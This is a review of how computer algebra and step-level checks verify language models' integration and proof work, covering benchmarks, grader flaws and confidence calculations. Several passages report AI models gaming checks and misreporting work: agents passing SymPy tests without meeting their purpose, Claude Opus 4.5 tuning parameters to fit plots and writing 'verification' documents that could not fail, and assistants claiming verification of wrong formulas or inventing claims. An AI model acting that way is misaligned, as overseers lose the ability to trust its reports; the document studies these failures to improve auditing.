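For several years, researchers have used differentiation to choose between models' answers. Kubota, Tokuoka and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses*, trained eight small models to integrate and kept whichever answer had a derivative that matched the integrand. The best single model solved 98.80% of 2,425 test problems, and the combination solved 99.79%, gaining 24 problems that the best model got wrong and another model got right.

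Differentiation can also help generate training problems. In one common approach, one model invents problems, another tries to solve them, and the first is rewarded when the second fails, so the first can earn rewards by inventing invalid problems. In *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026) made the first model supply an antiderivative with each problem and rewarded it only if SymPy confirmed that the derivative matched the integrand. They tested the trained solver on *AntiderivBench*, a benchmark that Piotrowski and Yang built from problems in the MIT Integration Bee, an annual competition. On the competition problems, the score of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, rose from 28.8% to 51.0%, compared with 30.5% under R-Zero, an earlier method that lacks this verifier. If SymPy fails to simplify a correct derivative, the system loses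 a valid problem, which does little harm to training.

ASyMOB and IntegralBench use checks mainly for grading. ASyMOB contains 35,368 problems, and Shalyt and colleagues grade an antiderivative by comparing it with a reference answer instead of differentiating it. They simplify the difference between the two and accept any constant. They also calculate the difference at five random points and require the same result each time. This comparison can reveal a jump that differentiation would miss. The earlier F, for example, equals Cantrell's continuous formula between −π and π but differs from it by 3.628 between π and 3π. The numerical test detects this only if the random points fall on both sides of π.

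Tang and colleagues removed free parameters from IntegralBench's 317 questions before testing any models. A language model, DeepSeek V3, wrote scripts that substituted random permitted values into each integral and its answer, and people checked the results. Each question therefore has a single numerical value, and a model gets no credit for finding the general formula.

The benchmark's check of exact formulas may be flawed. Each model gives a formula and a decimal value. According to the paper, DeepSeek writes code to evaluate the formula, and the grader accepts the formula if its value matches the model's own decimal value, not the reference value. A model that dropped the ½ in the running example could answer 3e⁴ + 1 and 164.794450, and the formula would pass because the two agree. The best model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, scored 56.15% on formulas and 50.16% on decimal values, counting a problem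 as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. If the grader worked as described, at least 19 of the formulas credited to that model were wrong, because a correct formula would pass only if the model's decimal value was also correct. But the paper also lists correct formulas with wrong decimals as a common failure, so the grader may have used the reference value instead.

These benchmark scores are out of date for leading models. The best results on ASyMOB, all about 78%, came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, and the IntegralBench results also date from 2025. In *Generate, Verify, Refine*, Belyy, Zuriel and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on about 1,500 hard integrals, some from ASyMOB and IntegralBench. They found that the leading models were already strong when they answered directly, but checking and retrying still added correct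 answers.

Their system, developed at the Technion in Israel and RISC, an Austrian institute for symbolic computation, checks integrals proposed by a language model. It differentiates antiderivatives and compares definite integrals with a numerical value. If an answer fails, the model tries again, either with feedback about the failed check or with only an instruction to retry.

One of their examples is the integral of x⁷cos(x⁴). The model first answers ¼x⁴sin(x⁴), whose derivative is x⁷cos(x⁴) + x³sin(x⁴). The extra term shows what the answer is missing, and the model's second answer, ¼(x⁴sin(x⁴) + cos(x⁴)), is correct. Another example is the integral of x²ln(1 + x) from 0 to 1, for which the model gives (1/3)ln 2 − 5/9, or about −0.3245. The numerical value is 0.18432, so the check shows that the answer is wrong but not how to fix it. The corrected answer is (2/3)ln 2 − 5/18.

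If retrying doesn't work, the model proposes a transformation of the problem, such as a substitution or a rewritten integrand. The system tests whether the new integral is equivalent to the original before any attempt to solve it. For a substitution, this takes something like the pull-back check, with a separate test of any limits. One integral contained x³ multiplied by logarithms of x + 2 and x + 3. The computer algebra system couldn't solve it and the language model got it wrong. The model then suggested rewriting x³ as (x + 2)³ − 6(x + 2)² + 12(x + 2) − 8 and solved the new version. Software can confirm this rewrite by expanding the brackets. Because the system tests the rewrite separately, a later failure can't come from it. Weaker models gained more from transformations than stronger ones did.

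The extra attempts raise the cost. Belyy and colleagues estimate that, for 100 integrals, Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $15.90 for direct answers and $52.53 for the full process, while DeepSeek V4 costs $1.74 and $10.79. For GPT-5.5 Pro they list $56.30 and $169.80, but the larger figure seems to count the direct attempt twice. Calculating it the same way as for the other two models gives about $113.

AlphaIntegrator, a 2024 system by Ünsal and colleagues, is designed to prevent mistakes instead of catching them at the end. A language model chooses each integration rule, and a symbolic program applies it, rejecting any invalid step. Although the language model has only 10 million parameters, the system solved 87.3% of 10,000 test problems, compared with 83.3% for SymPy's step-by-step integrator, which had generated the model's training data. AlphaIntegrator explored an average of 12.9 expressions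 per solved problem, while SymPy explored 25.6.

If the symbolic program is correct, AlphaIntegrator's derivations contain no false lines, so errors can't cancel. The auditor then has to trust that program instead of the model, and Ünsal and colleagues found several bugs in SymPy's integrator while comparing it with AlphaIntegrator. Valid steps also don't guarantee a continuous antiderivative. The substitution u = tan(x/2) is valid on each side of x = π, but it produces the jump in F. An auditor who wants a definite integral from such a system should still compare the result with a numerical value.

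## What passed checks establish about a chain of reasoning

A derivation can pass every check and still give a wrong answer, because checks usually test only part of what the answer depends on.

### When the conclusion follows

A derivation proves its conclusion if it starts from a correct reading of the problem and each later claim follows from the problem and the claims before it. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BiVerify*, write the condition on each claim as

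q ∧ c₁ ∧ … ∧ cᵢ₋₁ ⊨ cᵢ

Here q is the problem, c₁, c₂ and so on are the claims in order, ∧ means "and", and ⊨ means that the claim on the right holds whenever everything on the left holds. If every claim meets this condition, the first holds wherever the problem's conditions do, and so does each later claim, down to the last. A single invalid step breaks the argument, and the last claim must also answer the problem's question.

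Every later check can pass even when the starting equation is wrong. Suppose a problem asks for the volume of the solid made by rotating the region under y = x²e^(x²), from x = 0 to x = 2, about the y-axis. A thin vertical strip at x sweeps out a cylindrical shell with circumference 2πx and height y, so the volume is 2π times the integral in the running example, or about 517.717. If a model starts from π times that integral, its answer is half the correct one. The pull-back, antiderivative and whole-integral checks all still pass, because none of them tests how the model got from the solid to the integral.

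Misreading the problem has the same effect. If the question asks for the integral of x³e^(x²) and the model copies it as xe^(x²), the model can integrate that correctly and get ½(e⁴ − 1), or about 26.799. An auditor who checks the whole integral will find this mistake only if they take the integral from the question and not from the model's first line.

Mohsenvand, whose Sketchpad system builds algebra out of certified arithmetic, proves that the probability of a wrong answer is at most the sum of three probabilities: that some certified calculation is wrong, that some input was copied wrongly from the problem or an earlier result, and that the program would produce a wrong answer even from correct results. The bound holds whether or not the errors are independent. Perfect arithmetic removes only the first term, so if the other two were 2% and 1%, up to 3% of answers could still be wrong.

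Software can test the logic between steps more easily than the premises. *VeriCoT* (Feng, 2026) uses automated solvers to test whether steps follow logically, and leaves the premises in ordinary language for people or other systems to judge. False premises are a serious weakness for automated graders. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that its step-by-step checker accepted flawed proofs when they presented false mathematics, unfamiliar to the model, in a rigorous-looking form.

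*Transmission representation of the Josephson free energy beyond the short-junction limit* (2026) describes a project in which a physicist first had AI agents build SymPy tests of individual steps. The agents repeatedly passed a check without meeting its purpose. In one case, the code that printed a result already contained the derivation that the check was supposed to establish. The physicist then asked an agent to try Lean, which checks a complete statement together with its hypotheses, and Lean replaced the SymPy checks within days. But Lean doesn't check whether the statement describes the intended problem, so a person still has to read it.

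### Missed cases

Suppose a problem asks for every real number a with a² = 2a. A model divides both sides by a and answers a = 2. Plugging in 2 gives 4 = 4, so the check passes. But a = 0 also works, and the full solution set is {0, 2}.

```
>>> from sympy import symbols, solve, solveset, S
>>> a = symbols('a')
>>> p = symbols('p', positive=True)
>>> (a**2 - 2*a).subs(a, 2)
0
>>> solveset(a**2 - 2*a, a, S.Reals)
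{0, 2}
>>> solve(p**2 - 2*p, p)
[2]
```

The `subs` command tests only the value the model proposed. The `solveset` command finds all real solutions, so comparing its result with the model's answer reveals the missing zero. The last command misses the zero too, because the tester declared the variable positive.

Plugging in a = 2 shows that the equation holds if a = 2. The problem requires the reverse, that a must be 2 if the equation holds, and dividing by a is invalid when a = 0. Plugging in does catch extra solutions. For example, squaring both sides of √(x + 2) = x gives x² = x + 2, whose solutions are 2 and −1. Plugging −1 into the original equation gives 1 = −1, so the auditor can reject it.

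In *Grading the Graders*, Yajie Yin reports a case where a system answered a = 2 to a problem whose solutions were 0 and 2, and the answer passed a substitution check. Yin calls an answer correct if every proposed value works, and complete if no working value is missing. Testing the proposed values more thoroughly can't establish completeness, because a missing value isn't among them. Solving the equation again and comparing the two solution sets can establish it, but only for problems that the software can solve completely, such as polynomial equations of low degree.

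Checking sampled values can also miss errors. In one of Yin's runs of 20 problems, the system tested the final range of a parameter at sampled values and produced three false passes. Each error was either a missed solution or a gap inside the claimed range, and the sample did not include the value that would have exposed it.

Stronger models have made the same kinds of mistake in much harder problems. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution in which Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that two expressions were equal in general but proved it at only one point. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out. An AI grader, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted both steps, but human experts rejected them. *EternalMath* (2026), a benchmark based on research mathematics, also reports that models often identify a general pattern but neglect special cases.

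A local check can't flag a missing case, because the derivation has no line for that case. Someone has to compare the cases in the derivation with those the problem allows. One of the grading prompts in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) instructs the model to reject a proof for missing cases, for using a theorem without verifying its hypotheses, or for proving something other than what the question asked. A computer algebra system can help check for each of these flaws, but only after someone has noticed what to test.

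### Correct answers with faulty steps

In the previous section's derivation, two errors cancelled and left the right answer. Faulty reasoning behind correct answers is common in competition mathematics, and exact cancellation is only one cause.

In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 146 competition problems with definite answers, along with solutions written by the models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience judged the reasoning. They counted a solution as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps. Different experts reviewed each judgment in three rounds.

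| Source of problems | Problems | Correct answers | Correct answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| Total | 146 | 117 | 58 |

The models answered 80.1% of the problems correctly, but only 49.6% of those correct answers had sound reasoning. For OpenMathReasoning, the paper's table gives the share of correct answers with sound reasoning as 57.7%, and its figures imply that about 46% of all solutions were flawed. The paper's text instead gives 57.7% as the share of solutions that were flawed.

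Guo and colleagues sorted the faults into guesses from examples, circular reasoning, mishandled inequalities, calculation errors and other logical fallacies. A computer algebra system is good at finding calculation errors and some mishandled inequalities. But if a model tries a few small cases, spots a pattern and states it as the answer without proving the pattern, every equation it writes may still be true.

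The proportion is probably lower for integrals. Competition answers are often small whole numbers that a model can guess from a pattern, whereas few people or models would guess ½(3e⁴ + 1). But a model can also remember an answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) links sudden jumps to a correct answer with models recalling that answer instead of deriving it. The paper calls this link a correlation, since an easy or guessable problem could also explain the jump.

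*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports a similar result from Mahdavi and colleagues, who examined models' solutions to 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. When the final answer was right, the whole solution was correct 12.5% of the time for o1, 14.3% for o3-mini, and never for o1-mini, DeepSeek R1 or Gemini 2.0. All of these models are now well behind the best.

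*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 pieces of reasoning from three small models and found flaws in the reasoning behind 50% to 69% of their correct answers, depending on the model. On grade-school word problems alone, the range was 44% to 63%. The paper used an automatic score to classify reasoning as flawed, so a different cut-off would have given different percentages.

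A wrong step can also be harmless because the model ignores or repairs it. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) gave models partial solutions containing a planted arithmetic error. Some models called the error a typo, recalculated the value and reached the right answer. Another said it would correct any mistakes but never named the planted one. In the first case, a checker would be right to flag the planted step, but the flag would not mean that the final answer was wrong.

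### Grading every step

Pandit and colleagues found that a model can get most of its steps right and still rarely produce a fully correct solution. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Experts graded 1,860 steps in 200 solutions and marked 1,080 of them (58%) correct. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

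The experts marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake or relied on an earlier one, so a single early mistake could make them mark most of a solution wrong. A computer algebra system that checks each step separately would pass many of those later steps, since they may follow correctly from the mistake.

The researchers also tested 29 AI graders on the same steps. They scored each grader by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct steps it accepted and the share of wrong steps it rejected. A grader that accepts every step therefore scores 50%.

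| Grader | Judging each step | Judging whole solutions | Finding the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 89.7% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 85.7% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 78.2% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2% | 58.9% | 52.4% |

The weaker graders failed mainly by accepting wrong steps. The published scores imply that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each accepted about 98% of the correct steps, but that GPT-4.1 rejected only about 14% of the wrong ones and Claude Sonnet 4 about 44%. Asking a model to grade every step therefore does not guarantee that it will find the errors.

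Researchers have since tried to improve on these graders. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) rewrites a proof into separate modules and verifies each one. This method only matched its baseline on the share of Hard2Verify proofs in which it found every error, but it did better than the baseline on research papers. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses one stage to propose errors and another to check whether they are real. It aims to reject more wrong solutions while keeping nearly all the correct ones for human experts to review.

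### Testing a random sample of steps

An auditor may have time to test only some of the steps. Suppose a derivation has n steps, k of them are faulty, and the auditor picks m at random. There are C(n, m) ways to choose m steps from n, and C(n − k, m) of these avoid every faulty step. The probability of finding at least one fault is therefore

1 − C(n − k, m)/C(n, m).

For a derivation of 20 steps, this gives:

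| Steps tested | One faulty step | Two faulty steps | Four faulty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 45% | 72% |
| 10 | 50% | 76% | 96% |
| 15 | 75% | 95% | more than 99% |

These figures are illustrations that assume every set of m steps is equally likely to be chosen, a faulty step always fails the check, and a correct step always passes. If the check caught a faulty step only half the time, testing 5 of 20 steps would have a 12.5% chance of finding a single fault. With a perfect check, the auditor would have to test 18 of the 20 steps to have a 90% chance of finding a single fault.

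In this calculation, k should count only steps whose own check would fail. *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a cosmology example in which an AI grader used SymPy to check eight steps of a solution. Two of the steps evaluated integrals involving a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and both results were wrong by a factor of σ. The grader rejected those two steps and passed the other six, four of which used the wrong integrals but had consistent algebra.

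An auditor who tested two of these eight steps at random would find at least one of the two rejected steps with probability 1 − C(6, 2)/C(8, 2), or about 46%. Counting all six steps with wrong formulas as faulty would raise this to about 96%, which is far too optimistic for a local check. An instance check at σ = 1 would pass both wrong integrals, because they are correct at that value.

The same example contains two problems that the grader did not report. One step goes from 1 + bX > 0 to X > −1/b, which requires b to be positive, but the problem statement doesn't include that condition and none of the eight checks tested it. The last step's formula, as printed in the paper, contains 1 + erfc(y), but the script that supposedly confirmed it uses 1 + erf(y). With b = σ = 1, the printed formula gives 0.731 and the script's gives 0.777. Either the paper misprints the formula or the grader passed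 a line that didn't match its own script.

Random sampling also doesn't help with steps that the software can't test. Coverage is the share of a derivation's steps that the auditor checked with a test that could have failed. High coverage of one kind of step may still miss most of the errors. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, contains 150 planted errors, of which 44 are missing factors, 58 are wrong formulas or quantities, 14 are unit mistakes, and 34 are arithmetic slips. A checker that only recalculated the arithmetic in every step would find just the 34 arithmetic slips, or 23% of the errors.

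If a worksheet is missing a factor, such as a ½ dropped in a substitution, the calculation after it can still be correct. The check therefore has to test the step that should have introduced the factor.

Software does much better when someone has already specified the exact property a claim must satisfy. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a checker with fixed rules found all 553 planted faults in claims from two research papers and one engineering tool. AI judges given the same evidence found 61.8%, or 57.7% when they also had a calculator. The faults were variations on a small number of claims, so the perfect score may not hold for other papers.

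### How far a pass should raise confidence

Suppose 70 of a model's 100 answers are right, and a check flags half of the 30 wrong answers and none of the right ones. All 70 right answers and 15 wrong ones pass, so the chance that a passed answer is right is 70/85, or about 82%, compared with 70% before the check.

In general, if a share p of answers are right and the check flags a share d of the wrong ones without any false alarms, the chance that a passed answer is right is

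p/(p + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

The detection rate d has to apply to the kinds of error the model actually makes. If all 30 wrong answers came from misreading the problem and the check looked only at algebra, d would be zero and the chance would stay at 70%. The real-time checker of Elimelech and colleagues flagged 22% to 72% of wrong answers, depending on the model. With those rates, the formula would give a chance of about 75% to 89%. These figures are also illustrative, because the checker flagged some correct answers as well.

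False alarms weaken the evidence from a failed check more than the evidence from a passed one. If the check in the first example also flagged 20% of the right answers, 56 right answers and 15 wrong ones would pass, so a passed answer would be right about 79% of the time. But 14 of the 29 flagged answers would be right, so a flagged answer would be wrong only about 52% of the time.

The same calculation applies to the step graders in Hard2Verify. Of the 1,860 steps, 58% were correct. A step that Claude Sonnet 4 accepted had about a 71% chance of being correct, compared with only about 61% for a step that GPT-4.1 accepted.

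A second check helps to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses. In the example with 70 right answers, suppose another check also flags half the wrong answers, independently of the first. On average, 7.5 wrong answers would pass both checks, and the chance that an answer passing both was right would be about 90%. If the second check caught exactly the same errors as the first, that chance would stay at 82%.

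It is hard to make a check independent when the same model writes both the solution and the test. Alwani and Wang, in *Cross-Family Symbolic Verification for Contamination-Robust Selective Prediction on LLM Math Reasoning*, found that a model's errors spread into the tests it wrote for its own solutions. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, the false acceptance rate was 13.8% overall, rising from 1.4% at the easiest level to 30.8% at the hardest. A single average detection rate would therefore make a pass look too reliable on hard problems, where the model is also more likely to be wrong.

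Checking the answer and checking the steps differ enough that it is worth doing both. Zou and colleagues tested both checks on 170 competition problems with seven model settings. In their system, models judged the evidence with help from tools such as SymPy and revised a solution if a check failed.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answers, no checking | 45.6% |
| Checking the answer against the problem | 54.4% |
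| Checking the reasoning in order | 61.4% |
| Both | 65.7% |

The combined system corrected 261 wrong answers and made 22 right ones wrong. But the advantage of combining the checks varied. For GPT-5.4 mini without extended reasoning, checking the steps alone raised accuracy from 22.9% to 70.6%, and also checking the answer gave no further gain. In one DeepSeek setting, accuracy was 88.8% both before and after revision. These figures measure accuracy after revision, so they don't show how many errors each check detected.

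Showing a model more steps can make it worse at detecting errors. In *MedPhysBench*, GPT-6 Luna detected 98.6% of 143 planted errors when given only the result and 89.5% when given the full worksheet. An implausible result may have been easier to notice than an omission from a plausible calculation.

### Using SymPy to choose among many attempts

Checks can help to choose between answers even when they don't prove any of them right. Gao and colleagues tested this on TPBench, a collection of theoretical physics problems from undergraduate to research level, and on 20 of the harder problems from the AIME mathematics competition.

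For each problem, a model wrote 50 solutions. The researchers evaluated each final formula at five test inputs and kept one solution from each group with the same results. An AI grader then divided each remaining solution into steps, wrote a SymPy script for every calculation it could, and scored the whole solution 0 or 1. It repeated this ten times and averaged the scores. If several solutions came within 0.05 of the best average, the model compared them in pairs to choose a winner.

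The main comparison was with a majority vote, which picks the most common answer among the 50 attempts. The last column of the table counts the problems that at least one attempt got right, which is the most that any method of choosing an answer from the attempts could solve.

| Model and problems | Number of problems | Majority vote | SymPy grader | Any attempt right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, level 5 (hardest) | 11 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
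| Gemini 2.5 Pro, level 4 | 14 | 11 | 10 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AIME | 20 | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| o4-mini-high, level 5 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| o4-mini-high, level 4 | 14 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, level 5 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, level 4 | 14 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, level 3 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, AIME | 20 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

On the hardest level, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.5% with the SymPy grader, 36.4% with majority voting, and an average of 29.3% with a single attempt. That level had only 11 problems, so the grader's gain over majority voting was two problems. One level down, the grader did slightly worse than majority voting, at 71.4% against 78.6%, and on the competition problems both scored 80%. The results across all three models favour the SymPy grader overall, but many of them come from the same problems and are not independent tests.

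It isn't clear how much of the gain came from SymPy. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 3 of the 11 hardest problems with a simpler grader, in which the model was only prompted to judge whether each solution was correct. But the SymPy grader also went through each solution step by step, and the researchers say that both the rereading and the scripts contributed. Testing a grader that went through the steps without running any code would have separated the two effects.

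On levels 4 and 5, the grader divided solutions into 8.2 steps on average and used a script for 83% of them. It judged 88% of the steps correct. It needed a tie-break in 31% of the problems because solutions with different answers tied or nearly tied for the best score. At most one of those answers could be right, so wrong solutions often scored at or near the top. The tie-break did little better than chance.

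SymPy often couldn't handle the remaining steps well. Gao and colleagues list ordinary algebra, differentiation and integration as checkable, limits and approximations as partly checkable, and general tensor calculations and advanced path integrals as uncheckable with SymPy. The grader sometimes marked down correct solutions because it couldn't verify an advanced step.

Scripts that ran did not always test what they appeared to test. In a problem about particle production in an expanding universe, a solution needed the imaginary part of an integral and gave it as −√(k² − m²a²)/H, where k, m, a and H are constants in the problem. The grader rejected this and reported that the result should also be divided by a. Gao and colleagues point out that the grader's script started from a formula for the integral that the model had typed in and checked only a substitution, without calculating the integral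 itself.

The script as printed doesn't support the correction. With k = 4, a = 2 and m = H = 1, the typed-in formula has an imaginary part of −3.464, which agrees with the solution that the grader rejected. The reported correction gives −1.732. The integral in question, of √(16 + 4/(1 − 2x)²) from x = 0 to x = ½ + ¼i, has an imaginary part of π/2, or about 1.571, so the solution and the correction are both wrong. The grader was right to reject the solution, but a numerical check of the whole integral would have shown that the grader's explanation was also wrong.

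Yin's experiment in *Grading the Graders* had a much less encouraging result. The full checking system solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the model alone solved all 20 every time. The system had the model split each problem into parts, solve them and combine the results, with SymPy checking along the way. The SymPy checker had passed all 42 of its own tests. But the model sometimes gave it the wrong subproblem, so even a correct verdict didn't help, and sometimes changed the final answer after the checks.

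Gao and colleagues used SymPy to choose between solutions without changing them, on sets of problems where single attempts were right at most 72% of the time. Yin had the model solve problems by a different procedure, but it already got all of them right without checking, so the experiment could only show harm or no effect. It was also a small, single-author study of one model, deepseek-chat, and Yin did not measure how often the checker raised false alarms.

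## When the model says it has checked its own work

A model's derivation often ends with a statement that the model has checked it. Sometimes the reader gets only that statement, sometimes a script without its output, and sometimes a logged run that anyone can repeat, which is the only one of the three that shows what the test returned.

### A statement, a script and a logged run

One problem from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for North American undergraduates, is to find the integer a for which x² − x + a divides x¹³ + x + 90. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) reprints part of a solution by the model Qwen 72B. The model tried a = 2, wrongly stated that the roots of x² − x + 2 are roots of unity (numbers with some power equal to 1), and then gave 2 as the answer "after testing and verifying", although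 the solution contains no test.

Even when the answer is right, the model may have remembered it, guessed it, or worked it out without writing the work down. The model's statement that it checked its work is evidence only that it wrote the statement.

A script would have been more useful. Plugging in x = 0 and x = 1 shows that a must divide both 90 and 92, so a can only be −2, −1, 1 or 2. This SymPy session calculates the remainder for each:

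```
>>> from sympy import symbols, rem
>>> x = symbols('x')
>>> for a in (-2, -1, 1, 2):
...     print(a, rem(x**13 + x + 90, x**2 - x + a, x))
...
-2 2732*x + 2820
-1 234*x + 234
1 2*x + 90
2 0
```

The last four lines show that someone ran the test the model proposed and that it worked. A reader could run the test without those lines, but would have no remainders to compare with. Only a = 2 gives a remainder of zero, so the answer is correct. However, this run is not evidence that Qwen 72B tested anything.

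The output also has to come from the software that ran the code, because a model can type plausible output under a script that never ran. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) confirmed ten responses that described calculations the model had never carried out. Eight came from two versions of ClimateGPT, a model specialised in climate science, and two from Qwen-3.6-27B. The researchers found none in the leading models, but they searched only for suspicious wording.

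Readers can't reliably spot invented results by looking at them. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) asks readers which of two tables of results is real, then reveals that both are invented. It argues for records that a separate process creates during the run and that the author can't alter without being detected.

A genuine log can appear to support a false claim. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) warns that a number may appear in the output but belong to something else, so searching the log for it isn't enough. If a model claimed that a = −1 leaves the remainder 2x + 90, a search of the log above would find that expression, but on the line for a = 1.

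### A physics calculation with Claude Opus 4.5

In March 2026, Matthew Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard, published an account of supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation. The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. The usual approximations break down at one point in its distribution, and the goal was to correct the prediction there. Schwartz chose a problem that an expert could solve without AI. He gave Claude only written instructions and did not edit any files himself.

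By the end of the third day, Claude had written a 20-page draft. The equations seemed right and the plots matched expectations. Schwartz then read the draft closely and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree instead of looking for the errors. In a later plot, Claude left out one source of uncertainty because it seemed too large, then smoothed the curve.

Schwartz also asked Claude to verify that its formulas agreed with the known simpler result when expanded term by term. Claude repeatedly produced "verification" documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper. In one, Claude justified the coefficients by stating that it had constructed them to satisfy a consistency condition, so a test of that condition could not fail. When Schwartz objected, Claude conceded that the document was "not a verification". Similarly, a model could choose the constant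 in front of ∫₀⁴ ue^u du to make the result 82.397, then report the match as a check.

The most serious error was in the paper's central formula, which splits the prediction into factors that can be calculated separately. Claude had copied the formula from a different physical system without adapting it. All the later results depended on it, so checking only the algebra after it would not have revealed the mistake. Schwartz didn't notice the error at first and needed hours to confirm it. Claude fixed the formula after a short instruction to rederive one of its factors from first principles.

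Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check Claude's detailed calculations and treated agreement between all three as a good sign. The cross-checks caught many errors, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms. For example, none could correctly apply a standard convention for removing infinities, which left a stray log(4π).

Standard cross-checks from the field worked better. One tests that the prediction doesn't depend on an energy scale that physicists choose for convenience. Another tests that the full formula reduces to a known result in a simpler limit. Claude didn't know which checks to use, but once Schwartz named one, Claude carried it out in about five minutes. Each check exposed errors in the equations or the code. These checks compare the result with requirements from outside the derivation, so they can fail even when every line agrees with the one before it.

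Asking Claude to check again also helped, because it tended to stop after finding one error. But Schwartz found that under sustained pressure Claude would eventually give whatever answer the user seemed to want, even without justification. So a new answer after the fifth request may be a correction or a concession, and the auditor still has to test it.

After these checks, Schwartz judged the final paper correct and a valuable contribution, and estimated that Claude had made the work about ten times faster. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the account, and it covers one expert's project with a model that is now about a year old. It gives no figure for how often Claude falsely claimed to have verified something.

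### A formula with missing factorials

In *The AI Research Assistant*, Bui-Thanh (2026) reports a false claim of verification that a computer algebra system could easily have exposed. The project concerned Hermite quadrature, which estimates an integral from the values of a function and its derivatives at the two ends of the interval. Bui-Thanh's students had proposed a general formula for integrating by parts n times. An AI assistant tested it at n = 3 and found it was wrong.

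Bui-Thanh then asked the assistant for the corrected formula. It announced "a thorough verification" and gave a formula it called "fully correct", but the terms for the ends of the interval lacked factorials. A different assistant gave the right formula. Bui-Thanh used Claude and ChatGPT but doesn't say which made the mistake.

The article doesn't print the faulty formula, but a simple case shows how a missing factorial could escape a test. On the interval from 0 to 1, with n = 2 and the formula's free constants set to zero, the correct version is

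∫₀¹ f(x) dx = f(1) − f′(1)/2! + ½ ∫₀¹ x²f″(x) dx.

For f(x) = x², the right side is 1 − 1 + 1/3 = 1/3, which equals the integral. Without the 2!, it is 1 − 2 + 1/3 = −2/3. But at n = 1 the only factorial is 1! = 1, so a test there would pass with or without it. Some of the other factorials in the general formula make no difference until n = 4. An instance check therefore has to include values of n large enough for every factorial to matter.

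A claim of verification can also be true but provide little evidence. When Bui-Thanh asked an assistant to check a different proof by the students, it quickly called the proof "rigorous and correct". The proof was correct, but the reply gave a reviewer nothing to examine. Bui-Thanh was suspicious and asked the assistant to check the algebra in each step. It then wrote out a detailed check that made the human review much faster.

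Comparison with known cases also exposed an error. The assistant found a general formula for one constant and, without being asked, compared it with known results for n = 2 to 5. It gave a formula for the next constant without such a comparison. When Bui-Thanh asked for the comparison, the assistant admitted that the formula was wrong and later found the correct one. In another exchange, it tried to prove a symmetry by assuming that symmetry. Computer algebra might pass every equation in a circular proof like that, because the equations can all be true.

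*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) argues that a model's confidence is not evidence that its answer is correct, and that checks must come from a source whose tests the model cannot pass just by agreeing. It cites BrokenMath, a benchmark that asks models to prove false theorems, on which the strongest model tested produced a confident "proof" about 29% of the time.

### Newer models

The evidence on newer models comes mostly from individual cases. Ran and colleagues tested models on 436 problems in atmospheric science, requiring each model to write a program whose output became its answer. GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning was the most accurate, at 97.6%. But on a separate problem about how pollution spreads, its explanation named the required Turner coefficients as the ones it had used, while its code used the Briggs coefficients. The rest of its solution was correct. Recalculating its arithmetic would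 not have revealed the substitution. Ran and colleagues could see it because they had the code as well as the explanation.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session with Claude Fable 5 in September 2026. The model produced accurate tables from result files, but it also made three unsupported claims about how the experiment worked, including what one of the scripts did. It presented both in the same confident tone. The paper's author noticed inconsistencies and checked the source documents, and Claude then admitted it had made up the claims. So a stronger model may still mix checked and unchecked statements, but one session can't show how often this happens.

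### Correct steps that may not have produced the answer

Computer algebra can test whether a stated expression is correct, but not whether the model relied on it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes written reasoning that is sufficient for an answer from reasoning the model needed to reach it. The five lines of the running example are enough to derive 82.397, but a model that wrote them may not have needed them to get that answer.

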